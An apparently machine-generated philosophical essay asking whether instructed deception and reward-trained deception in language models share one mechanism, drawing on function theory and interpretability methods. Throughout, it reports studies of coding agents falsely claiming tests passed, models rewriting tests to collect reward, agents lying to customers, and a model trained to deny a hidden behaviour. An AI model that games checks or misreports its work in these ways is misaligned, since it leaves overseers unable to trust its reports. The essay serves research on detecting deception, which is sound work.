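# Causal history and causal role: when do two deceptive behaviours in a neural network share one mechanism?

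## Two ways a model can come to deceive

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue any text it receives. Companies deploy these models as assistants that answer questions, write software and report on their own work. Some of those reports are false even though the model's internal state contains the correct information, and researchers have begun to look inside models for the processes that produce these falsehoods. The processes may look alike in two models, or in one model on two occasions, but have arisen in very different ways. It is then unclear whether they are one mechanism or two.

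Suppose a coding assistant edits some software and runs the tests. One test fails. The assistant represents that the test fails, but reports that all tests pass. In case A, its prompt contains an instruction to make this false report. This is instructed deception, in which a model states what it represents as false because of an instruction in its prompt. In case B, the prompt contains no such instruction, but an automatic grader used earlier in development accepted confident claims of success without checking them, and training on its scores made such claims more likely. This is deception from reward pressure, in which a model misleads without being instructed to, because training rewarded outputs that misled.

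False reports of this kind are fairly common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected under challenge, 21 misstated the outcome of a check. One agent had cut a code checker's output down to a summary line, which showed only that the checker had run, and then reported that the code was clean. A later run found a formatting error. Yang and colleagues count any claim that the records contradict or fail to support, so their figure includes careless mistakes and is not a rate of deception. They also point out how case B could arise, since an evaluator that credits a stated success without checking the records rewards the report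 rather than the work.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed something close to this. They gave two small models programming problems, with a reward of 0.5 if the code compiled and a further 3 if it passed every test. They also gave the models write access to the tests, but never prompted them to use it. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps of training, mostly without success, because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the models' code failed. They went back to solving the problems for a while, but after about 25 steps they returned to the tests and replaced the checks with print statements, which pass whatever the code does. Reward produced this behaviour without anyone asking for it, though a rigged test is not quite a false report.

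### What a mechanism is

Philosophers of science largely agree on what "mechanism" means. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the common core as a set of entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so as to produce or maintain a phenomenon. A clock's gears and spring, for example, keep time only in the right arrangement. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes an example from an image-recognition network. A team at OpenAI traced how parts that respond to simple edges feed parts that respond to short lines, which in turn feed parts that respond to curves. This explains the phenomenon, curve detection, by showing which parts produce it and how.

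We cannot yet count mechanisms using this definition alone. In an influential account by Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), which Rabiza summarises, a mechanism's identity depends partly on the conditions under which it starts and stops. Different starting conditions do not seem enough to show that cases A and B involve two mechanisms, although a strict reading of this account could imply that they do, since an order starts the deception in only one of them. A doorbell with one button at the front of the house and another at the back is still one doorbell if both buttons close the same circuit. The more interesting comparison is between what happens in each case after the deception starts.

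Whether two deceptive behaviours share a mechanism also depends on the level of description. Williams and colleagues argue that a complex system has no single correct division into parts, and that researchers should choose a division by how well it helps them understand, predict and control the system. Any two false reports share a mechanism if the description is as coarse as "a language model writing text", while two models with different training never share one if the description includes every number in them. The question therefore has a useful answer only at a level in between, where a part is large enough to have a function and small enough that two models could differ in it.

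### The parts of a language model

Language models are neural networks, which are long series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The weights are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how strongly each operation affects the next. Training changes the weights, which then normally stay fixed. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, so they differ from one text to the next. The order to lie in case A changes only the activations, whereas the reward in case B changed the weights long before the conversation began.

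Training usually proceeds in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective set, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Further training can start from any checkpoint, and researchers can compare checkpoints to see what a stage of training changed.

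The activations at one layer form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which amounts to a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, for instance from honest to deceptive. Wu and Tang found theirs by writing pairs of sentences that differed only in one concept, such as deception, recording the activations for each sentence, and averaging the differences over 60 pairs:

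d = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the list of activations for the sentence in pair i that expresses the concept, hᵢ⁻ is the list for its partner, and N is the number of pairs. To compare two directions u and v, researchers take the cosine of the angle between them, (u · v) / (|u| |v|). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In so many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a moderate cosine suggests that two directions are related. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, computed separate directions for fabrication with and without instruction in the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their cosine was 0.519, against about 0.011 by chance, so the two directions overlap but are far from identical.

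A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where an observer with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples even though the pond makes no use of it. To learn what a network uses, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a direction to the activations and observe the output. When Luikham added a fabrication direction to the model's activations, average fabrication scores on uninstructed prompts rose from 6.2 to 45.9 on a 100-point scale. In patching, researchers replace some activations in one run with activations from another run or another model. If the output changes, the replaced activations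 helped produce it.

The same difference between carrying information and using it helps explain what it means to say that the coding assistant "represents" the failed test. According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream theories of representation require that a pattern of activation carry information about the thing represented, that it influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and that the model be capable of getting the thing wrong. An assistant would plausibly meet these conditions if some internal pattern tracked test failures, led it to attempt repairs when asked to, and occasionally appeared when a test had passed. A probe alone could confirm only that the pattern carries information about test failures.

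Even with that condition met, the two cases may not be deception in the same sense. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think it unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character on request, as in case A, intends anyone to believe the falsehood. They also worry that trained behaviour, as in case B, may be a learned reflex, like that of a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, with no thought for what its owner will conclude. Smith and colleagues contrast such conditioned deception with tactical deception, in which the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's beliefs, and they see no reason to assume in advance that the two have much in common internally. The example specifies that the assistant represents the test as failing in both cases, but not whether it represents what its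 reader will believe.

### An instruction, an incentive and a reward

A third kind of case is often confused with the other two. Suppose the prompt doesn't order a false report but mentions that the client will pay only if every test passes. If the assistant then misreports, the deception is incentive-prompted, meaning that the model misleads because its prompt describes something to gain by it, without an instruction or special training to do so. Luikham's "spontaneous" deception is of this kind, since the prompts included an incentive to deceive. The label fairly distinguishes it from instructed deception, but can wrongly suggest that the experiment tested what reward training produces.

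Some models lie much more often when instructed to than when given only an incentive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which eighteen models act as customer-service agents. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and only conversations where it answered correctly count towards the rate of lying. The model then receives either a business incentive to deny the claim or an explicit instruction to deny it with a false explanation. With customers who started out distrustful, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9.38% of cases under the incentive and 87.50% under the instruction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 53.12% to 85.94%, and GPT-5.5 did not lie under either. The instruction prompt also assigned a deceptive role and included worked examples, so the difference cannot be attributed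 to the instruction alone.

In the same study, fine-tuning for honesty reduced lying under the incentive, while training that favoured the company's interests did not increase it beyond noise. These were modest experiments on a few models, and they do not rule out reward teaching a model to lie. But a model can face an incentive to lie in its prompt even if no reward has taught it to respond that way. Reward can also teach a model to lie habitually, without any incentive in the prompt.

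### What sets a mechanism going and what builds it

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguished two things people may want to know when they ask why something happened. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate his distinction with a thermostat that someone has wired to a garage door. The day warms up and the door opens. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause, and it explains only why the door opened just then. To explain why warmth opens the door instead of starting the air conditioning, one has to ask about the wiring, which someone may have installed to cool the house or perhaps as a joke. Dretske called this second kind of cause a structuring cause; "formative cause" is a plainer name. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives a computer example in which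 moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

Another of Lockery and Stich's illustrations, in which a light triggers a rat to press a lever, is closer to case B. The light has this effect because, during training, pressing the lever while the light was on brought food, and the internal state that registered the light gradually came to cause the movement. In case B, the failed test corresponds to the light, the coding assistant's false report to the press, and the grader's approval to the food.

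Seen this way, comparing instruction with reward is lopsided because they are different kinds of cause. The instruction triggered the mechanism in case A, whereas the reward built, or helped to build, the mechanism in case B. Each case has both a trigger and something that built the mechanism.

| | What sets it going | What built it |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: instructed | An order in the prompt to report success | Pretraining, then training to follow instructions, partly by reward |
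| Case B: reward pressure | A failed test and a request for a report | Pretraining, then reward for reports that the grader accepted |
| Incentive-prompted | A failed test and a described gain from reporting success | Pretraining and general later training, with no special reward for misleading |

The top right cell is the easiest to overlook. A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers train it to do so, and Wu and Tang list general instruction following among the abilities that reinforcement learning now improves. So reward is probably a cause of instructed lies as well as unprompted ones. Similarly, a second rat that presses its lever at a spoken word learned to do so through food, just as the first rat learned its response.

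Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, adds that an event is a structuring cause only relative to a later effect and to some background condition that the effect needs, and that the event must have been the triggering cause of that condition. The grader's approval triggered a change in the weights on the day of training, and it counts as formative only with respect to today's false report. Ludwig rejects Dretske's larger theory, in which the structuring causes of behaviour explain how reasons work. He objects, among other things, that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour, because its effect depends on the person's other beliefs and desires. This objection doesn't undermine the distinction between triggering and structuring causes, but it suggests some caution about case B. A state that registers a failed test presumably also contributes to repairs and to honest reports,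 so reward need not have built that state. Reward may have changed only what the state leads to when a report is due.

An instruction can become a formative cause. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) wrote prompts telling a model to behave in a hidden way and to deny it when asked. They collected the model's answers, had another model make small edits, and fine-tuned the original model on the edited answers with the prompts removed. One of the resulting models treats the user as female when it translates into French and says so in its written reasoning, but denies any such knowledge when the user asks. The user's question triggers the denial without any instruction in the prompt, but the model acquired the behaviour by training on text that an instruction had produced. Sorting cases by whether an instruction appears in their history would therefore put this model with case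 A, while sorting by the current prompt alone would put it with case B.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, show how several causes can combine. They took checkpoints from a capability-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and another copy on documents implying that it rewards honesty. Every copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first set of documents and 9% after the second. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The task that triggered the behaviour was the same throughout. The documents supplied a belief about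 the grader, and the longer run of reinforcement learning seems to have increased that belief's effect on the model's behaviour.

A fair comparison of cases A and B therefore has to identify both the trigger and the formative cause of each. Researchers can vary the trigger alone by testing one checkpoint with and without the order. They can vary the formative cause alone by giving the same prompt to checkpoints from before and after the reward training. If a single checkpoint produces both kinds of false report, the two share the same weights and training history, so they can differ in origin only if different training episodes shaped the parts of the network that produce them.

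Suppose that work shows the same parts doing the same job in both cases. There is one mechanism if we go by causal-role function, which is what a part now contributes to some capacity of the whole system. We could instead go by selected-effect function, which is the past effect that explains why training kept parts of that kind. There are then two mechanisms if training kept one arrangement because it carried out instructions and the other because it got reports past a grader. Biologists would also ask about homology, which is sameness through descent from a common ancestor. On that criterion, the count depends on whether both arrangements derive from a single one in an earlier checkpoint, whatever they do now.

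## One mechanism: the case from present causal role

Causal-role function is the criterion most favourable to counting one mechanism, because it ignores history. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, introduced it while describing a common kind of scientific explanation, in which a scientist explains what a whole system can do by citing simpler things that its parts can do and the way the parts fit together. He defined what it is for a part X to function as an F in a system s:

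1. The function is relative to an account, A, of how s is able to do something, G.
2. X is able to do F in s.
3. A explains appropriately and adequately how s can do G, partly by citing X's ability to do F.

Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, illustrate the definition with a jaw (s) that can crush things (G). One muscle (X) can contract and so pull two bones together (F). If a good account of crushing includes this contraction, then contracting is the muscle's function relative to that account. An account of another ability, such as keeping the animal warm, might give the same muscle a different function.

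For the coding assistant, G might be the ability to report the opposite of a test result that it represents correctly, and X might be a group of components that reverses the result before the assistant reports it. None of the three conditions concerns how X arose, so X can meet them whether or not a lenient grader helped produce it. Cummins held that a part's function cannot explain why the part is present, but *Functional Analysis and Etiology* disputes this.

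### Measuring function without history

When Amundson, a philosopher, and Lauder, a biologist, wrote their paper, most philosophers of biology took a trait's function to be the effect for which natural selection had favoured it. Amundson and Lauder replied that functional anatomists already work with something very close to Cummins's notion. Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert set out a vocabulary for the field in 1965. They defined the form of a bone or muscle as its shape and constitution, and its function as the physical and chemical properties that arise from that form. An anatomist can measure both without any hypothesis about evolution. Knowing that a fish eats snails may prompt an anatomist to study its jaw, but the anatomist does not use that fact to analyse how the jaw crushes. If the fish turned out to make mating sounds with its jaw as well, the muscles would still do what the anatomist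 had measured.

Researchers do something similar when they steer or patch a network, and a difference between Cummins and the anatomists matters for how they do it. Bock and von Wahlert counted everything a part could do among its functions, whether or not the animal used it, and suggested studying a muscle at 40% of its resting length even if it never contracts by more than 10% in life. Cummins counts only the abilities that the explanation cites. Steering with a large added vector can resemble studying the overcontracted muscle, because it shows what a component would do under activations that may never occur in use. Patching in activations from another real run usually stays closer to what the network normally does.

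Amundson and Lauder show that we can say what a part does without knowing its history, and they add that biologists rarely know the history of selection anyway. But they don't use function to decide whether two parts are the same. Anatomists identify a bone by features such as its connections and its origin in the embryo, and only then study its function. They treat bird wings and butterfly wings as different parts, although both are used for flight. Inferring "one mechanism" from "same causal role" therefore requires a separate argument.

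### Why present causes might settle the count

The argument starts from the reason interpretability researchers look for mechanisms, which is to explain how a model produces its outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes the aim this way and treats the relevant kind of explanation as causal. Once training has ended, the causes at work in a conversation are the weights, the prompt, the activations that follow from them, and any random choice among possible next words. The grader in case B changed the weights, and it can affect today's report only through them. If someone typed the same weights into an empty network by hand, that network would make the same false reports from the same present causes. So if the parts in cases A and B do the same things and are organised in the same way, a second mechanism would add nothing to the explanation of either report.

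Researchers sometimes build networks without training them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to n exactly once. Some sort the list first, while others look for duplicates. They then compiled the programs into transformers, the type of network used in most language models. We can explain how one of these networks reaches its answer by following the steps of its program, even though no training process kept or discarded any of its parts.

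The claim about present causes seems secure for a network with fixed weights, but critics can question whether an explanation of how something works should mention only the causes now at work. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists explain how bodies and brains operate using a minimal notion of function and a notion of normal, proper function, rather than Cummins's notion as he originally defined it. Proper functions may depend on past selection. Neander grants that they lack the relevant causal power but argues that they can still help to explain a complex system. Millikan (2021), another leading defender of selected-effect functions, treats both her own notion and Cummins's as apparently useful in biology. Both positions are compatible with the claim that two networks can work in the same way despite different histories, but they leave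 open whether "mechanism" should mean only the way a thing works.

### Making "same causal role" exact

The theory of causal abstraction gives a more exact test for comparing two networks than asking whether they "do the same things", which is too vague. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the theory to define when a physical system carries out a given computation. They describe both the system and the computation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. For a neural network, the variables in the low-level model are activations, and those in the high-level model are the steps of an algorithm that a person can understand.

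To intervene on a variable is to override its rule, most simply by holding it at a chosen value. The patching described earlier is usually an interchange intervention, which holds a variable at the value it would have had if the input had been different. The high-level model H is an abstraction of the low-level model L if there is a translation between them such that, for every permitted intervention i,

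τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. The map τ translates the network's state into a state of the algorithm, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The equation requires that we get the same state of the algorithm whether we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it.

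Trained networks rarely store a high-level variable in a neat set of neurons. In one experiment that Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss, a network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or both were mismatched. No group of neurons corresponded to the step of checking whether the first two objects were the same. The researchers found that step only after rotating the activation space, which amounts to looking along directions in the space instead of at single neurons.

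Two processes have the same causal role relative to H if H is an abstraction of both. To test this, a researcher swaps the corresponding internal values in each network and checks whether the effects match H's predictions.

### A toy deceiver

Suppose a network only reports whether some tests passed. K is the result the network represents as true, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. D is a deceive signal, also 0 or 1. The network reports K when D = 0 and the opposite when D = 1. In case A, D becomes 1 when the network reads an order to misreport. In case B, D becomes 1 when the network recognises that a grader will score the report.

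Suppose the tests fail. In both cases K = 0 and D = 1, so the network reports success. If we patch in the value of D from a run with no order and no grader, the high-level model predicts an honest report of failure. If we patch in only K, from a run in which the tests passed, the model again predicts a report of failure, because the network reverses the patched-in K = 1. That report is true of the tests but contradicts what the network now represents. The two cases have the same causal role from K and D onward if all such patches have the predicted effects in both.

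The swap of K is a real test, because reward could easily have built something different. The grader in case B accepted confident claims of success, and a network could satisfy it by reporting success whenever D = 1, whatever the value of K. An order to "report that everything passed" could have the same effect in case A. This rule and the reversing rule give identical reports whenever the tests fail:

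| Values in the network | Report if D reverses K | Report if D forces a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests, no swap (K = 0, D = 1) | Success | Success |
| D swapped in from an honest run (K = 0, D = 0) | Failure | Failure |
| K swapped in from a run that passed (K = 1, D = 1) | Failure | Success |

Ordinary runs in which the tests pass would also reveal the difference. But a researcher who collects only false claims of success, because those are the cause for concern, could find that D controls them in both models and conclude too quickly that the models work the same way.

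If D does reverse K in both cases, we can extend the high-level model backwards to include what sets D. In case A this is O, the presence of an order, and in case B it is G, the recognition of a graded report. Intervening on O changes the report only in case A, and intervening on G changes it only in case B. The two cases therefore share the part that produces the falsehood but not the part that sets it off. Whether they share one mechanism depends on whether the mechanism begins at D or earlier, at O and G.

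A single checkpoint could also contain both arrangements, with D = 1 if either O or G is 1, like the doorbell with two buttons. One high-level model would cover every case, but it would still contain two detectors, and a developer could disable one without changing the other. This is why the boundary matters in practice. Holding D at 0 would prevent the false reports in both cases, but making the network ignore orders to lie would prevent them only in case A.

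A critic could object to beginning at D, because the causes of a state belong to its causal role as much as its effects do. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention both causes and effects when they describe how internal states come to represent things. By that standard, D might represent an order in case A and a grader in case B, even if its effects on the report are identical. As a claim about the whole process, this seems to me only partly right, since K and the reversal of K have the same causes and effects in both cases.

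The criticism does apply to D itself. Matching effects are good evidence that the two networks share a way of turning a represented truth into a false report, but much weaker evidence that they are in the same state when they do it.

### Are causal roles too cheap?

Almost any effect can count as a function if we choose a suitable capacity to explain. The critics whom Amundson and Lauder answer point out that clouds would then have the function of making rain in the water cycle, and the heart's mass would have the function of contributing to the animal's weight. If roles are this easy to find, it means little that two processes share one.

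Cummins replied that some analyses explain far more than others. An analysis is worth more if the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and if the parts are organised in a complex way. He accepted that this draws no sharp line. Amundson and Lauder compare two imaginary jaws. In one, a strong muscle forces two bones together, and citing its force hardly explains the crushing. In the other, a much weaker muscle moves a bone into position at the right moment in a cycle of rolling and grinding. This analysis is informative because the muscle's contribution is simpler than the crushing and different from it.

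By this standard, the finding that adding a "deception direction" makes a model more deceptive resembles the first jaw, because it explains the ability to deceive by almost the same ability. The explanation of the model with K and D is somewhat better, because storing a value and reversing it are simpler than misleading someone and different in kind, though their organisation is still simple. Two cases that share only a direction have less in common than two that share a process with several steps, each of which a researcher has tested separately.

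The objection also has a more technical version for neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025). It implies that if we place no limits on how we translate between network and algorithm, then under mild conditions every network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it. Roughly, the network must be large enough to hold the algorithm, and its layers must lose little information. Any two networks with the same outputs would then have the same causal role.

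This can happen in a variant of the toy model that has no deceive signal, where the network stores K but computes its report directly from the prompt. A researcher can still define D as 1 whenever the report differs from K, and D will have the right value on every run. But to "set D to 0", the researcher must rewrite the rule for the report so that it copies K, whereas in a network with a real deceive signal, changing one internal value is enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard work through a circuit with the same property.

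Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept contrived translations like this one if the aim is only to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs. But usually we also want to predict what a model will do with new inputs, and for that the variables should be ones the network actually uses. One plausible restriction is to allow only linear translations, such as directions. Small recurrent networks are known to violate this restriction, but they knew of no large pretrained language model that does. They also cite evidence that variables located in this way help to predict how a model will handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in an unfamiliar currency. For deception, D should likewise keep having its predicted effects when the order is reworded or the grader is of a new kind.

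### How fine should the description be?

A second difficulty, met earlier, is that the count depends on the level of description. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this in five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy from earlier in a sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C, for example, they should produce D. The researchers kept this task fixed but used words that were more or less common in the models' training data. For each condition, they searched three times for a circuit, meaning a small set of components and connections that preserves most of the model's performance, and found 75 circuits in total.

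In the largest model, two circuits for words of different frequency shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. But two circuits for words of the same frequency shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the circuit search itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues then swapped activations between runs with rarer and more common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, and this rate was almost the same whether or not the two runs used words of similar frequency. The swaps therefore suggest that the circuits are one mechanism, although counting connections would suggest many.

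The method of testing a circuit also mattered. A strict test keeps only the connections that the search selected. A looser and more common test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. For the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy in the largest model was 85 percentage points higher under the looser test than under the strict one. A researcher using only the looser test could easily think that these connections were nearly sufficient by themselves.

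Swaps and transfer tests are useful only if they can also detect separate mechanisms. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determined whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. In six of these networks, disabling different groups of components confirmed that the two rules used separate routes. Connections specific to one route did not help on the other, whereas those specific to one word frequency had helped almost as much on other frequencies. An order to lie and the recognition of a grader could likewise select separate routes within one network, and this kind of test could detect them. But it might still miss a difference in D, because the study compared connections between whole components and did not look for specialised features inside a component, where a single direction would be.

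Sun and Toneva's six hand-written programs show how the number of mechanisms falls as the description becomes coarser. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate, and used the variants' internal representations to score how hard it was to tell one program's variants from another's. A score near 1 means that the variants are indistinguishable by this method. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs, and 0.01 between the sorting programs and the two that look for duplicates. There are six mechanisms if we count programs, two if we count broad strategies, and one if we consider only what the networks achieve.

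Sun and Toneva prove that a notion of "same mechanism" must depend on a level of description. If we can choose the level freely, any two models that give the same outputs on a task share an interpretation, because we can always describe both as a single step from input to output. "Same mechanism" would then mean no more than "same behaviour". Cummins's definition already limits this freedom by tying each function to a particular capacity and a particular account.

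Williams and colleagues advise choosing a description for its usefulness, which gives some guidance here. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a remedy for instructed lies will also work on lies from reward pressure. The developer needs a description that distinguishes reversing K from always claiming success, since a remedy might depend on that difference. The description should also include whatever sets D if the remedy acts on that. It can leave out wiring differences that no swap or transfer test can connect to a difference in the report.

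## Two mechanisms: the case from what each was selected for

A causal-role analysis can explain how a heart pumps blood without explaining why animals have hearts. Philosophers who define functions by past selection want a part's function to explain why the part is there. Larry Wright proposed the basic definition in 1973: the function of X is F if X is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of X's being there. Wright meant "because" to cover deliberate choice as well as natural selection, so a doorstop and a kidney can both have functions. Neander's 1991 definition, which Amundson and Lauder quote alongside Wright's, covers only evolution. Neander defines a part's proper function as whatever parts of that type did that helped an organism's ancestors or their relatives reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part.

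The formula can look circular, since an effect seems to explain its own cause. Garson, another defender of selected functions, answers with the example of zebra stripes. Biting flies tend not to land on striped surfaces, and partly for that reason, striped zebras in the past left more offspring than unstriped ones. The effects of those earlier stripes, rather than the effects of present stripes, help explain why zebras have stripes now.

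*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a historical definition of the same family. The definition is theoretical, like defining gold by its atomic number, and need not match everyday usage. Millikan's main objection to definitions without history is that they deal badly with parts that cannot do what they are for. A Cummins analysis cannot cite a capacity to pump in a heart too deformed to pump. On a selected-effect account, pumping is still that heart's function because ancestral hearts were selected for pumping. Its history determines what it is supposed to do, whether or not it can. History also separates functions from side effects. Thumping is a side effect because, unlike pumping, it did nothing to keep hearts in existence.

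The difference in what training selected for supports counting two mechanisms. Suppose the same parts turn a represented failure into a claim of success in both cases. In case A they are arranged this way because doing what the prompt asked earned reward, and in case B because misleading reports did. Now suppose each mechanism is triggered by accident, and each assistant falsely tells a user who wanted the truth that the tests passed. The mechanism in case A has malfunctioned, because nobody asked for a falsehood, while the one in case B has done what training kept it for. If the same event is a malfunction in one and a success in the other, they seem to be different kinds of mechanism. Neander thought that biologists classify most parts this way, grouping healthy and deformed hearts by what hearts are supposed to do. But Griffiths (2006), in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*,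 argues that sorting parts by selected function depends on first sorting them by descent.

However, different functions do not always mean different mechanisms. Garson accepts that one trait can have conflicting functions if different selection processes have acted on it. For example, the same antibody might have evolved to attack foreign particles and then acquired the function of attacking healthy tissue through selection within one person's lifetime. Similarly, if a single checkpoint used one arrangement for both kinds of false report, training could have given that arrangement two functions. The argument from different functions to different mechanisms works better for two separately trained models, whose arrangements may or may not belong to one kind. Even then, it assumes that reward training is the sort of selection that creates functions, and that this training selected for misleading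 someone.

### Is reward training selection?

Consider an idealised form of reward training. The model has some probability p(y) of giving each possible response y to a prompt, and each response has a reward r(y). One update multiplies every probability by exp(r(y)) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p′(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z

Here p′(y) is the new probability, and Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)) over all responses. Suppose there are only two responses, a deceptive report with probability 0.02 and reward 1, and an honest report with probability 0.98 and reward 0. In the first update, the deceptive report gets a weight of 0.02 × 2.718, or about 0.054, and the honest report gets a weight of 0.98. Dividing by their sum, about 1.034, gives the deceptive report a new probability of about 0.053. Each further update multiplies the odds of deception by 2.718.

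| Updates | Probability of the deceptive report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.98 |

Biologists use an equation of the same form for competing types in an asexual population, with fitness in place of exp(r(y)). Only relative reward matters, just as only relative fitness does, so rewards of 6 and 5 would produce the same table as rewards of 1 and 0. A response with a probability of exactly zero can never spread, however high its reward would have been, because the update multiplies existing probabilities. The process therefore needs existing variation, as natural selection does. The two small models that Wu and Tang trained had such variation, since they were already trying to rewrite their tests in the first training steps.

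Real training uses gradient descent instead of applying this rule directly. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. In the example with two reports, let a single adjustable number, z, be the logarithm of the odds of deception. The idealised update adds 1 to z every time. An ordinary gradient step of size 1 adds p(1 − p) on average, where p is the current probability of the deceptive report, and this is only 0.0196 at the start. Deception would need close to 60 gradient steps to reach even odds, instead of about four idealised updates. Both rules favour the deceptive report, but under gradient descent, how quickly deception becomes more likely depends on how the network encodes the choice as well as on the reward.

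Whether either process can create functions depends on the theory of selection. Traditional versions require copying, as when zebras' offspring inherit their stripes. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson 2016) drops this requirement. It defines a trait's function as an activity that helped the trait to be reproduced or retained, in competition with others, within a population. Neurons do not have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them new functions. Learning by trial and error also qualifies. An infant may discover that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a softer one. The disposition to cry piercingly is then retained over the alternatives, and attracting the father becomes its function. Case B is very similar, with the grader in the father's place.

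The phrase "within a population" is meant to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, so hardness explains why the hard rocks are still there, yet nobody thinks that a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson at first replied that the rocks do not affect one another's survival and so are not a population. Critics then described rocks that do, for example by smashing into each other as they roll down a mountain. In the latest version, a population consists of individuals of one type that affect each other's prospects by using a common resource, as animals do when they drink from the same pool. Rolling rocks are not a population in this sense, because they damage each other without competing for a resource.

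Competing reports come fairly close to meeting this condition. Probabilities must add up to 1, so any share that the deceptive report gains comes from the honest one. But a report does not use probability as an animal uses water, and it does not last after the model has written it and the grader has scored it. The disposition to write such reports does last. The resource that dispositions share is perhaps the occasion for acting, since an infant can give only one cry at a time and an assistant can submit only one report. If the infant's disposition can acquire a function, there seems to be little reason to deny that the assistant's can too.

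It is harder to find a population of internal parts. Gradient descent alters one set of weights in place, without adding or removing any, and no rival network without the reversing component need ever have existed and lost. Buller gives a standard formulation of the selected-effect theory that requires selection for a trait over alternative items, and here the alternatives are missing. A defender could reply that stripes get their function from what they contributed to the success of zebras, even though stripes themselves don't reproduce. A component might likewise get its function from what it contributed to a successful disposition. This reply is reasonable, but zebras without stripes presumably did exist, whereas the network without the component may be only hypothetical.

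Developers also select in a more literal sense when they train ten versions of a model and release the one with the highest score. That selection explains why the released network is in use, but it may not explain why the network contains a particular component, because the network could have scored highest for reasons unrelated to that component.

Reward training therefore seems similar enough to selection to give dispositions functions, at least if trial-and-error learning does. It is more doubtful that reward training gives functions to a network's internal parts, and the argument for two mechanisms depends on those functions too.

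### What the grader rewarded

Elliott Sober distinguished between selection of objects and selection for properties. He illustrated this in 1984 with a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through layers of holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all the smallest balls are green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since a large green ball would have stayed at the top.

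The grader in case B was a script that did not verify the reports, and it would have accepted the same sentence if the tests had passed. So there was selection of false reports, but selection for a confident claim of success. Among reports on failed tests, being false and being accepted always went together, as being green and being small do in the toy, but being false did not itself help a report get accepted, and no person believed it. On this history, the mechanism's function is to get reports past the check, and misleading people is a side effect, as thumping is a side effect of the heart's pumping blood.

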